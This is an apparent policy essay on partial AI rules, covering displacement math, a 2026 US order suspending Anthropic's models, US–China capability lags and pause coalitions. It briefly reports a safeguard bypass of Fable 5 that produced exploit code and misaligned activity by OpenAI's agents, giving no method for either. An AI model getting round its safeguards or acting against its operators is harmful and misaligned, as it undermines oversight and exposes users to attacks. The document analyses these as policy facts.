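A partial rule can change total harm by making insiders safer, moving activity to outsiders, and leading outsiders to take more or less care. The first two effects are easy to compare when harm is additive.

Let insiders carry out a share a of all AI activity. The rule cuts the harm per unit of their activity by d, to a new rate p. Outsiders cause harm at a rate q, which is higher than p. Before the rule, the average harm per unit of activity is

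a(p + d) + (1 − a)q.

If a share x of all activity then moves to outsiders, the average becomes

(a − x)p + (1 − a + x)q.

The difference between the two, and so the reduction in harm, is a·d − x(q − p). The term a·d is what insiders' extra care would save if nobody moved. The term x(q − p) is the additional harm from the activity that did move. The rule helps only if

x < a·d/(q − p).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that companies run 100 large AI projects a year, 60 of them at developers bound by the rule (insiders) and 40 at other developers (outsiders). Before the rule, 2% of insiders' projects and 4% of outsiders' projects cause a serious accident. The rule cuts the insiders' rate to 1%. The total number of accidents would stay the same if the rule caused 60 × 1/(4 − 1) = 20 projects to move from insiders to outsiders.

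| Projects that move to outsiders | Insiders' expected accidents | Outsiders' expected accidents | Total | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.8 | – |
| 0 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 0% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 57% |
| 20 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 100% |
| 30 | 0.3 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 133% |

When 30 projects move to outsiders, the accident rate across all projects rises from 2.8% to 3.1%. A regulator who counted only the companies under its authority would call the rule a success, because insiders' accidents have fallen by three-quarters. The leakage rate corrects for this by dividing the rise in harm among outsiders by the fall among insiders. The rule reduces total harm when the leakage rate is below 100%.

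Some projects may stop altogether. If 30 leave the insiders but 10 of those are abandoned, total accidents are 2.7, slightly fewer than without the rule. A study that measures only how much business the insiders lose will therefore overstate the displacement.

Outsiders' care matters as much as their numbers. If their harm rate changes by c, the break-even displacement becomes

(a·d − (1 − a)c)/(q + c − p).

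If outsiders' rate rises from 4% to 4.5%, the break-even in the example falls from 20 points to about 11. If the rate falls to 3.5%, the break-even rises to 32. At a rate of 5.5%, the rule achieves nothing even if no project moves. Outsiders might become less careful because they are rushing to win insiders' customers, or because they expect insiders to do the safety work, as the model's maker does in the game by Laufer and colleagues. They might become more careful if they adopt insiders' methods or expect the rule to bind them next.

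The formula can mislead for misuse because it treats the activity that moves as average. Ordinary customers may put up with a new safeguard, but an attacker whose requests it blocks has a strong reason to go elsewhere. Suppose 1% of insiders' users cause all of the insiders' harm, and the rule blocks them. If they all move to outsiders and do the same damage there, the whole benefit in the example disappears after a shift of 0.6 points, although the formula would put the break-even displacement at 30 points. For misuse, knowing where the blocked users went is more informative than knowing how many customers left.

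### When displacement is harmless, or is the aim

If outsiders are safer than insiders (q is below p), every project that moves reduces harm. In the example, if outsiders' accident rate were 0.5%, the rule would cut total accidents from 1.4 to 0.8 if no projects moved, and to 0.65 if 30 did. Even if outsiders are less safe than insiders under the rule, the rule cannot backfire, however many projects move, as long as outsiders are no worse than insiders were before it. Restricting a developer after a serious accident is therefore less risky than restricting one for its size, provided that the accident is a sign of unusual carelessness.

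A rule can also slow outsiders' progress. Developers who are behind learn from the leader, so they may have less to copy when it slows down or stops offering its best model. If this makes outsiders' systems less dangerous, q falls as well. In the example where 30 projects move, a fall in q from 4% to about 3.6% is enough to return total harm to its original level. How strongly followers depend on leaders has to be measured, and the same dependence would make a leader's restraint reduce frontier-driven harm more than a simple comparison of lead times suggests.

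The hardest case is a rule meant to influence who leads. Safety and redistribution are harder to separate here, because who leads may itself affect expected harm. The formula still works if a is the probability that an insider leads and x is the fall in that probability. Suppose a careful insider has an 80% chance of being first to reach some powerful capability. The probability of a disaster is 5% if the insider gets there first and 10% if an outsider does, so total risk is 6%. A rule that cuts the insider's risk to 4% but lowers its chance of leading to 60% raises total risk to 6.4%. The rule reduces total risk only if it lowers the insider's chance of leading by less than about 13 points.

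Amodei makes an argument of this form, with a high value for q, when he refuses to accept a slowdown that lets China overtake. People who think a Chinese leader in AI would be about as safe as an American one will set q close to p and accept far more displacement. Some people value national leadership for reasons unrelated to accidents. An article on Tech Policy Press quotes the US government's aim of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". A government with that aim would count a rule that moves capability to domestic companies as a success even if total harm is unchanged, and a rule that improves safety but weakens the lead as a failure.

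### A test case: the order of June 2026

Few partial rules have started and stopped abruptly enough to show their effects, but the US restriction on Anthropic began and ended within three weeks. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave a small group of organisations Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive cybersecurity work. Three days later the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The order did not affect its older models or its rivals' products. Graylin and Rosenwasser, writing in Lawfare, describe the order as the first US export control on an AI model rather than on the chips used to train one.

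The government's letter is not public, so the public knows the reasons for the order mostly second-hand. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of it. An article on Tech Policy Press reports, citing a single source, that officials also feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and could copy its abilities. These two explanations imply different safety benefits. If the concern was the bypass, the benefit depends on what it would let an attacker do that other models would not. If the concern was copying, the benefit would be slower progress among outsiders.

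Anthropic's account suggests that the order did little to reduce the danger from the bypass. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said that the technique had uncovered only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. Its later post, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), reported that weaker models found the same vulnerabilities in tests, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot. The researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code that exploited one of the flaws, and every model that Anthropic tested could do the same, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic wanted the order lifted, so these tests are not independent. Zvi, in *AI #173*, agreed during the ban that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could easily find the same weaknesses. If that is right, the danger that prompted the order was a weakest-link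 harm, and suspending access to one model left it possible through several others.

The order led Anthropic to train a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it reported blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. Zvi had argued that Anthropic could not fix the problem, because a model that is good at repairing code must be able to find the flaws in it. Anthropic admitted that the classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding, roughly as Zvi had expected. Anthropic says that government testers judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. That is reassuring about Fable 5, but it also suggests that the model was not especially unsafe before the order.

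#### Where the users went

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) provides the best measurement of how the order changed use. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can add the name of the model to the work it helps produce. Hua used these labels to follow 297 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub who had used Fable 5 during its three days on sale. Hua compared their pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, with those of 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never used Fable 5.

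| Period | Share of the 297 developers' Claude-assisted pull requests that named Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 on sale, 9–12 June | 82.3% |
| During the ban | 0.9% |
| After its return, 2–15 July | 26.9% |

During the ban, 74.6% of these pull requests named Opus 4.8, so most of the visible use moved to an older model from the same company. Including pull requests made without Claude, developers opened 4.8 a day each before Fable 5's release, 5.0 during the ban and 5.2 after it. The share of pull requests accepted within a week was only 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). Losing the strongest model had little effect that Hua could detect on these developers' work, so they would have had little reason to switch to a rival.

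Hua selected the developers through their use of Claude and broke down by model only the work that carried a Claude label, so the percentages leave out anything they did with a rival's tool. Acceptance is also a weak measure of quality here, because in a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the people who opened them merged 95%, usually with no approval from anyone else.

Daily traffic data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to hundreds of models, provide evidence that users went to rivals. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post that uses these data, found that Anthropic's share of traffic fell from 20.7% in the week of Fable 5's release to 17.6% in the last full week of June. GLM, a family of models from the Chinese company Zhipu, reached 6.7%. The post concluded that GLM had taken Anthropic's customers.

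The figures support a weaker conclusion. Zhipu launched GLM-5.2 just after the ban began, at about a tenth of Fable 5's price, and it would probably have attracted customers anyway. The blog's table also shows GLM with no traffic in early June, although the blog's own daily figures show an older model, GLM-5.1, processing about 63 billion tokens (fragments of text) a day, nearly 2% of the total. Compared with the week before Fable 5's release, Anthropic's share fell by only 1.5 points, from 19.1%. Its weekly traffic rose over the same period, from about 4.6 trillion tokens to 5.63 trillion, because the whole market was growing.

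These shares give a rough idea of how much safer the order had to make Anthropic to reduce total harm. Suppose that OpenRouter represents the whole market and that the order caused all of Anthropic's fall from 20.7% to 17.6%. The order would then have reduced total harm only if d, the cut in Anthropic's harm rate, was more than 15% of q − p, the remaining gap between outsiders' harm rate and Anthropic's. Measured from the week before the release, the figure is 8%. A modest safety improvement would have been enough in either case. But if the bypass gave attackers nothing new, d was close to zero, and even a small shift to less careful developers would have raised total harm.

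The ban was also too short, and came too early in the model's life, to show much about lasting displacement. Few companies had built anything on Fable 5 after three days. Even a month after launch, it accounted for only 6% of the Anthropic tokens bought by customers of Ramp, which handles business spending, according to the investor Tunguz. Restricting a model that thousands of firms relied on could displace far more activity.

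Several observers expected the larger effect to come later, as foreign customers decided they could not depend on American models. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on national AI capability. An article from the think tank CEPA argues that the ban helped Chinese open-weight models, which no government can switch off. Investors seem to have agreed, as shares in the Chinese developer Zhipu rose by a third the following Monday, according to *Investor and Informant*, from the newsletter AI Central. Businesses were also reassessing their dependence on US technology, according to *Anthropic's AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* (Shen, 2026). However, share prices reflect what investors expect, and these reports do not establish how many customers have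 moved since.

#### What the order did to rivals and to risk

The restrictions soon extended beyond one company. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reported that, by the time the order ended, the White House had asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI complied but said this should not become the long-term default. Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for the severity of safeguard failures with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Both developments would make outsiders more careful, which is the third effect in the break-even calculation, but neither reached Zhipu or Moonshot. Zhipu's founder called the US restrictions "deeply regrettable" and promoted GLM-5.2 as fully open.

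The order also withdrew Mythos 5 from the organisations that were using it to find and repair flaws in important software. Two weeks later, on 26 June, the government restored access for about 100 of them, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). If attackers had access to weaker models that were good enough for simple attacks while defenders lost the best available tool, the net effect on cybersecurity could have been negative.

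Nobody appears to have measured whether attacks or accidents rose or fell during the ban. Nineteen days is a short time to detect a change in rare events, and a fall in misuse of Fable 5 would be hard to distinguish from attackers moving to another model. At most, the evidence suggests that visible use mostly stayed with Anthropic and that removing one particular bypass probably did little for safety. The case for a larger safety benefit rests on the reported fear of copying. AI Central claims that the order cut off Chinese laboratories that had been training on Claude's answers. But older Claude models remained available, and the newsletter gives no figures for any effect on Chinese progress.

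The change in who led was easier to see. Fable 5 had been the strongest public model for three days, and its removal left OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the best one on sale, according to The Next Web's *Fable 5 was beating GPT 5.5 on every major benchmark*. The frontier of capability did not move, because Anthropic still had the models and the order did not forbid it to train new ones. Any danger from Anthropic's internal use of its most capable systems also remained, though its foreign staff could no longer work with them. When he lifted the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the work with Anthropic would "strengthen America's leadership in AI", but the evidence from OpenRouter suggests that the immediate gains went to a Chinese company.

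### The charge that safety rules protect incumbents

Critics of AI regulation worry more often that rules will help leading companies than that they will hurt one, as the June order did. Fudenberg and Koh cite the investor Ben Horowitz and the writer Cory Doctorow, who warned in 2026 that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their rents (profits above what open competition would allow).

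Safety rules that protect large developers from competition usually do so through fixed costs. Suppose that audits, legal advice and documentation cost every developer $20 million a year. That is 4% of revenue for a company with sales of $500 million and 0.1% for a company with sales of $20 billion. The larger company, which may have helped write the rule, can support it publicly and easily pay the cost while smaller rivals struggle.

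Companies can also benefit when a rule binds a competitor. Amazon has invested more than $8 billion in Anthropic and hosts its models, but it also sells rival models on the same cloud service, which the June order did not cover. AI Central reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally called senior officials the day before the order. Amazon may have acted purely out of concern for security, and as a major investor it stood to lose from Anthropic's troubles. Still, a regulator that relies on warnings from competitors needs an independent way to check them. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that governments, too, could misuse access restrictions, as political leverage over companies.

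Supporters of regulation reply that most proposals exempt small firms, as the thresholds in SB 53 and in Anthropic's proposed federal rules do. A start-up that adapts an existing model or trains a modest one would pay nothing. This is a good answer for the smallest firms but a weaker one for a developer just above the thresholds, which pays nearly the same fixed cost as a company forty times its size.

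How much the exemption reduces safety depends on the kind of harm. For additive harm, the effect is usually small. In the earlier example, the accident rate was 1% for developers under the rule and 4% for those outside it. If exempt firms carry out 5% of all activity, the exemption adds 0.15 points to the overall accident rate. If freedom from the rule helps them grow to 25%, it adds 0.75 points, and the threshold is then displacing activity to them. For frontier-driven harm, an exemption does no damage while the exempt firms are far behind. For weakest-link harm, it can defeat the purpose of the rule, because a single small developer can publish dangerous weights. If LawAI's lawyers are right about better algorithms, thresholds based on computing power will become less reliable for both frontier-driven and weakest-link harm.

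Within one country, critics can rarely object at full strength both that a rule entrenches incumbents and that it displaces activity to outsiders. If the rule strengthens the large insiders, activity moves towards them rather than to outsiders. If it burdens insiders enough to drive customers away, it does little to protect them. Both objections can hold at full strength when some outsiders are abroad. A costly American rule could drive small American developers out of business, leave the largest ones with a bigger share of the domestic market, and still push customers to Chinese models that no American rule covers.

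## What unbound developers do when others slow down

If the leading developer stops alone, the frontier stops advancing only until another developer catches up. How long that takes depends on the size of the leader's advantage and how fast the others are moving. People who agree about the dangers of AI disagree widely about both.

### The time a lead can buy

Suppose the leading developer is G months ahead of its nearest follower, where a month means the progress a developer makes in one month at full speed. The leader stops, and the follower continues at a fraction v of full speed. The follower makes v months of progress each calendar month, so it catches up in G/v months. Until then the frontier does not advance, which gives safety work time to progress.

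If a developer with a seven-month lead pauses, the frontier stands still for 7 months if the follower works at full speed (v = 1) and for 14 months if it works at half speed (v = 0.5). After that the follower sets the frontier, and the danger depends on how careful the follower is. A leader that wants to stay in front has to resume sooner. A pause of T months reduces a lead of G months to G − vT, so a three-month pause reduces a seven-month lead to 4 months if v is 1 and to 5.5 months if v is 0.5.

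Pacing, or slowing down without stopping, uses up a lead more slowly than a pause does. If the leader drops to a fraction u of full speed while the follower moves at a fraction v, the gap closes by v − u months of progress each month. A leader with a seven-month lead that drops to half speed would stay ahead of a full-speed follower for 14 months. If the follower also dropped to half speed, the lead would never close. How long the lead lasts therefore depends largely on whether followers slow down when the leader does. They will if they rely heavily on fast-following, which means making progress more cheaply by learning from, copying or training on the output of the developer ahead.

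### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, has made the most thorough estimate of G for the United States and China. It found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Epoch combines scores on many tests into a single index. For each day, it calculates how long ago the best American model last scored no higher than that day's best Chinese model, treating scores within one point as equal. The 14-month gap dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. The data end in December 2025.

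Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so how far open models lag behind closed ones is a useful cross-check. Epoch AI estimated that the lag averaged four months between January and late May 2026. Its test was generous, counting an open model as caught up with an older closed model if it scored higher in at least 5% of statistical resamplings of the data. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months. The average gap on the index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

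Later estimates of the lag are close to six months. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* reports that a joint US and UK government assessment put Moonshot's Kimi K3 about six months behind on cyber tasks. In November, a reply to Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, pointed out that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October, scored 162 on Epoch's index. GPT-5.5 Pro had first passed that score on 23 April.

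Other measures make American and Chinese models look almost equal. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a Stanford report that found a performance gap of only 2.7% between the two countries' best models. That is compatible with a six-month lag, because models six months apart can get similar scores on the same test.

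Epoch's figures probably understate the American lead. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them to public ones. It also dates models by their release, and Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, write that American companies appear to use their best models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, cites evidence that Chinese labs tend to rush their models out, and in a December 2026 analysis it added two months to the American lead, bringing it to about nine months.

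### How much followers owe to the leader

The Institute for Progress tried to separate what Chinese developers can do with their own computing power from what they gain by copying. According to ChinaTalk's account of the analysis, the top American labs have about 16 times as much AI compute as Chinese labs, even including what the Chinese labs rent abroad. If capabilities grow with compute as they have in the past, this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimated that copying recovers about 6.5 of those months, leaving a lead of about 6.5 months, which is close to the observed gap.

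The estimate of copying rests on little evidence, such as DeepSeek's experiments in training smaller models on its R1 model's answers. One way to test it is to convert months into compute. Sixteen times the compute is four doublings and is worth about 13 months, so each doubling is worth about 3.25 months. Copying that recovers 6.5 months is worth two doublings, or a fourfold saving in compute.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an independent assessment, guesses that training on a stronger model's output can cut the compute a developer needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. A fourfold saving fits that range. The assessment's evidence is also patchy. In DeepSeek's experiments, the savings were several-fold on one science test and more than a hundredfold on a mathematics test. The developers of Olmo 3, an open model, used a sixth as many tokens as rivals of its size, partly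 because of other improvements. A threefold saving would recover about 5 months and a sixfold saving about 8.

Followers can also copy ideas. Epoch notes that academics nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI introduced the first reasoning model, several labs followed within months. But even a follower that understands an innovation on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months for a new training run, and leaders copy good ideas from followers too. Epoch also doubts that labs with less compute find new ideas faster, since AI labs use most of the compute they buy for experiments.

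America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* treats Chinese labs' steady lag behind American ones as evidence of copying, arguing that the gap would not stay at a few months year after year if Chinese labs innovated independently. The institute campaigns for tougher measures against China. But one would also expect a steady lag if the ratio of American to Chinese compute had stayed about the same, and Epoch guesses, with low confidence, that it has.

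The compute figures are in dispute. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the national advantage at 9 to 1 and one leading American lab's advantage over a Chinese counterpart at about 3.5 to 1. At 3.25 months per doubling of compute, a 3.5 to 1 advantage gives a lead of about 6 months without any copying. Compute alone would then explain nearly the whole gap, and followers would depend on the leader much less than the Institute for Progress believes. The choice of which labs to compare therefore matters as much as the evidence about copying.

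#### From the lead to the follower's speed

If the Institute for Progress is right, its figures also give a rough value for v. If all the American frontier companies stopped developing new models today but kept selling their existing ones, the nearest Chinese lab could keep learning from those models and would catch up after about 6.5 months. Copying could take it no further, and its own compute would not support that level of capability until 13 months after the stop. It might therefore stay at the American level for another 6.5 months before advancing the frontier. In that case the frontier would stand still for 13 months, as if v had been 0.5.

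Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* makes the same point by comparing the follower to a water-skier, who may briefly go faster than the speedboat but never overtakes it. Epoch is less sure, because a follower that catches up cheaply can spend its savings on a breakthrough of its own. The standstill could therefore end after 6.5 to 13 months.

### Two ways of slowing down

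ChinaTalk's analysis compares two policies the United States could adopt without an agreement with China. One limits the compute or methods companies may use, for example by restricting the use of AI to automate AI research. The other lets companies keep building but requires them to hold new models longer for testing before release. ChinaTalk concludes that the limits would substantially reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it, while the longer holds would probably preserve the lead and might widen it.

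Limits on compute shrink a lead less than they seem to, because each step up in capability needs several times more compute than the last. The table applies the rate of 3.25 months per doubling to smaller American compute advantages, assuming Chinese compute stays the same. It shows where the lead would settle, since a cut in compute would take months to have its full effect.

| American compute advantage | Lead from compute alone | Lead if copying always recovers 6.5 months | Lead if copying always recovers half |
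|---|---|---|---|
| 16 to 1 | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 8 to 1 (half the compute) | 9.8 months | 3.3 months | 4.9 months |
| 4 to 1 (a quarter) | 6.5 months | none | 3.3 months |

Halving every American lab's compute would therefore leave between half and three-quarters of the lead. Cutting compute to a quarter of its current level could eliminate the lead. The last column is probably the better guide, since followers have less to copy from a leader that is only slightly ahead. The effects of limiting methods are harder to quantify, because nobody knows how much automated research will speed up progress.

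Delaying releases has a different effect, which depends on how much Chinese labs rely on American models. Suppose American labs' best internal models are nine months ahead of Chinese models, and the labs release them after two months, so the public lead is seven months. A rule then delays release by another six months. If Chinese labs take nothing from American models, they stay nine months behind the internal models and only one month behind the public ones. If they rely on American models so heavily that they lose the full six months, they fall 15 months behind the internal models and stay seven months behind the public ones. ChinaTalk expects something close to the second outcome, because it estimates that fast-following is worth slightly more than 6.5 months, counting cheaper data and other benefits of arriving later.

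American labs would lose revenue during a hold on model releases, but ChinaTalk argues that the money would not necessarily go to Chinese companies. The hold would need to cover every leading American lab. If Google released on schedule while OpenAI and Anthropic waited, Chinese developers would still have new models to learn from, and Google would take customers from the other two.

Testing models for longer before release protects the lead better than limiting compute or methods, but it does less to reduce some of the dangers. Longer testing should reduce misuse, but the frontier inside the companies would advance as fast as before, and unreleased models can also do harm, as the Hugging Face breach showed. Fist and Khan add that long delays between internal use and release could give a single company a large private advantage in cyber operations or persuasion. Limits on compute or methods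 would slow progress on internal models as well. ChinaTalk suggests combining the two policies, which would give up some of the lead in exchange for slower progress while reducing what followers can copy.

### The argument from compute

Parrack, writing for the research organisation Forethought in October 2026, argues that the American advantage of having nine times as much compute is more durable than a research lead of a few months, which he thinks is the wrong thing to protect. He assumes that pacing measures, such as capping the compute that labs use for research while they continue to deploy AI, are good for safety. He asks only whether the United States can adopt them without losing its advantage.

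More compute speeds up research because a lab can run more experiments and AI researchers at once. The speedup is smaller than the compute advantage because research can't be divided up perfectly. Parrack estimates that a lab with 3.5 times as much compute does research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, which is roughly the square root of its advantage. An American lab with that advantage could therefore match its Chinese counterpart's research speed with about 29% of its compute and use the rest for safety and security. It could also, for example, use twice as much compute for research as the Chinese lab and slowly extend its lead.

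Without copying, a follower moving at 1/1.9 of the leader's speed would fall nearly six months further behind every year, but Epoch's index shows no such trend from 2023 to 2025. Either fast-following made up the difference or most of the speed advantage is still to come. Parrack leans towards the second explanation because he expects compute to convert into research speed increasingly well as AI improves. If fast-following did make up the difference, stopping it would leave followers at a v of about 0.53, close to the 0.5 that follows from the Institute for Progress's figures. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both estimates rest on counts of chips.

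Parrack also thinks pacing may not slow developers much overall. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents. A steadier pace might avoid such setbacks. It would also give American labs time to protect their models from spies. Without that protection, he argues, the American lead is illusory.

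He considers three ways the argument could fail.

**China might pool its compute when the United States cannot.** *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that national totals matter less than whether China can concentrate enough chips in one lab. When the largest American cluster had about 100,000 advanced chips, CSIS judged that China could match it and might keep pace up to several hundred thousand. But at Parrack's ratio of 9 to 1 between American and Chinese AI compute, any American lab with more than 11% of its country's compute could still match all of China's combined. Pooling would also mean taking chips from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, which need them for their own businesses. CSIS expects a single frontier training run to need millions of chips by 2030, which would make it harder for China to gather enough.

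Export controls might fail while the United States slows down, which would change the compute ratio that Parrack's case relies on. Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reports, citing the Institute for Progress, that China gets nearly a quarter of its compute by renting it remotely and a further fifth from smuggled chips. If each doubling of compute is worth 3.25 months of progress, losing both sources would put Chinese labs almost three months further behind, while doubling their compute would bring them about three months closer. Parrack's case is therefore stronger for a pause of a few months than for one lasting years, during which China could build much more of its own capacity.

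The United States might lose its lead by accident, but Parrack's figures are somewhat reassuring. Even if American and Chinese models were equally capable, the United States could run about nine times as many, enough to set several AI defenders against every attacker. If China spent half its compute on research and one American lab matched that, the United States would have 17 times as much compute left for deployment as China, or 15 times as much if three American labs each matched it separately. Having more models would help against ordinary cyberattacks, but less against harms that depend on how capable the most advanced system is.

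### The case that a pause gives the lead away

Opponents of a one-sided pause have a case even if China is not nearly level today, as long as the lead is at the low end of the estimates or followers speed up when they see the leader stop. The table shows how long the frontier would stand still in different cases, where v above 1 means that the follower moves faster than before.

| Lead when the leader stops | v = 0.5 | v = 1 | v = 1.5 |
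|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 months | 4 months | 2.7 months |
| 7 months | 14 months | 7 months | 4.7 months |
| 9 months | 18 months | 9 months | 6 months |

There are reasons to think v could exceed 1. Chinese companies and the state would have more to gain from extra effort if they could take the lead within months. Chinese start-ups are unprofitable and must keep releasing models to raise money, so they can't wait. Beijing has shown no interest in slowing down alongside the Americans. Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* reports that *China Daily*, a state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal a "self-serving bid for profit". Trivium's Kendra Schaefer thinks China takes AI risk seriously but rejects the idea that its own progress is the problem. Even if she is right, Chinese labs would have little reason to pause when the Americans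 do.

The export controls that limit Chinese compute might not last either. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that export controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI, partly because of smuggling and leaky enforcement. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent* states that Zhipu built GLM-5 entirely on domestic chips, and rates the model as similar to Claude at coding. China also added more than 540 gigawatts of power capacity in 2025, compared with 54 in the United States, according to SAN's *The US is winning the AI race*. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* argues, however, that China still struggles to manufacture chips at scale and that the software for them is buggy and poorly documented. It forecasts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for at least the next few years.

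If American labs capped their compute, researchers who want to run the largest experiments would have more reason to go elsewhere, and investors might follow them. An investor in Shanghai similarly told Mint that Chinese engineers may leave if they cannot get chips. SAN cites Stanford figures showing that the number of AI researchers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, but that fall happened while American labs were working at full speed, so it doesn't show that a pause would drive researchers away.

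The most serious worry is that a lost lead could be impossible to regain. Once AI systems do most of the research, whoever has the best system improves fastest, so a gap of a few months could grow. In its scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if it tightened controls now, and warns of near-parity if it did not. If leads can lock in this way, a pause just before research becomes automated would set a developer back far more than the same pause in 2024. The G/v formula would not capture this because it assumes constant speeds.

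A U.S. lab that lost the lead would still have advantages in catching up that Chinese labs never had. It would have much more compute, and it could learn from Chinese open-weight models. It could lose that second advantage if the leading Chinese lab stopped publishing its weights, and Alibaba has recently shown signs of withholding its own. The United States might also notice too late that it had been overtaken, since outsiders cannot see a Chinese company's internal models.

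Politicians often argue against slowing down in a way that would apply however large the lead was. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, said that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China" and that every month therefore counts, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulation. Fist, Khan and colleagues also want to extend the lead in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, but to buy time for managing the risks. Abu Baker argues that a pause of about a month would not endanger the lead even now, which is almost certainly right on the estimates above.

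### Observations that could settle the dispute

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their defences against copying. This is close to an experiment on how much followers depend on the leader. Anthropic reported early evidence that copiers were collecting 90–99% less data, though it expects attackers to find ways around the new defences. If the defences hold and the Institute for Progress is right, Chinese developers' lag should widen over 2027 from about 6.5 months towards 13. If the defences hold but the lag stays the same, followers depend on the leader less than supporters of a one-sided slowdown believe.

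| Observation | If followers depend on the leader | If they can keep going alone |
|---|---|---|
| Overall lag once copying is harder | Widens by several months | Stays about the same |
| Coding compared with other skills | Chinese models fall behind most in coding | No particular difference |
| A long hold on all American releases | Chinese progress slows some months later | Chinese models arrive as usual |
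| After a Chinese lab draws level with a paused leader | It stalls | It moves ahead |

Chinese labs appear to have copied most heavily in coding. According to ChinaTalk, one company, MiniMax, accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributed to Chinese copying in February, and it focused on coding.

A wider lag would not prove that the loss of copied data caused it. The US Commerce Department made it much harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad at about the same time, and Tencent's president has admitted that its model training will slow. Alibaba's case may help separate the two effects. Anthropic attributes 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, and Mint reports that the company is believed to have a large stockpile of American chips, which should soften the effect of the new rules for a while. If Alibaba's models fall behind in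 coding before its chips run short, the loss of copied data is the more likely explanation.

Forecasts by people in the industry are less reliable than measurements like these. Tang Jie, who runs Zhipu, said early in 2026 that the gap between American and Chinese AI might be widening. In June, Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable in early 2027, and Tang replied that it "won't take that long". Musk's date implies a lag of about seven to nine months, in line with Epoch's average, so if he is right, the old pattern will simply have continued.

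Anthropic's six-week delay will reveal little about how far Chinese labs can advance on their own, because they can still learn from OpenAI and Google. Only a pause by all the leading American companies would test that.

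## How large a group can hold together

Even if the leading American companies paused together, each could still resume alone, and developers elsewhere could ignore the pause. How many would stay in such a group depends on what each gains by being outside it. Economists have studied this question since the early 1990s, mostly for pollution treaties, because no authority above governments can enforce them.

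A coalition is stable if no member would gain by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider would gain by joining (external stability). Economists had already applied these two tests to price-fixing cartels. In *Strategies for the international protection of the environment*, Carraro and Siniscalco (1993) also required profitability, meaning that members do better in the group than with no agreement. They found that groups meeting these conditions exist but include only a fraction of the negotiating countries.

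### A stable group of three

A simple model has several identical developers. Each one that holds back bears a cost c, perhaps in lost sales. Its restraint gives every developer, including itself, a benefit b, perhaps a lower chance of a disaster that would hurt them all. In this model, b is smaller than c, so no developer holds back on its own. If m developers hold back, each of them gets bm − c and each of the others gets bm.

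Each developer first decides separately whether to join a group. The members then choose together what is best for the group, and each outsider chooses what is best for itself. A group of m members gains by holding back only if bm is at least c, so it needs at least c/b members. The size of the stable group is the smallest whole number at or above c/b.

With ten developers, c = 4 and b = 1.5, c/b is about 2.7 and the stable group is three.

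| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that left would get |
|---|---|---|---|
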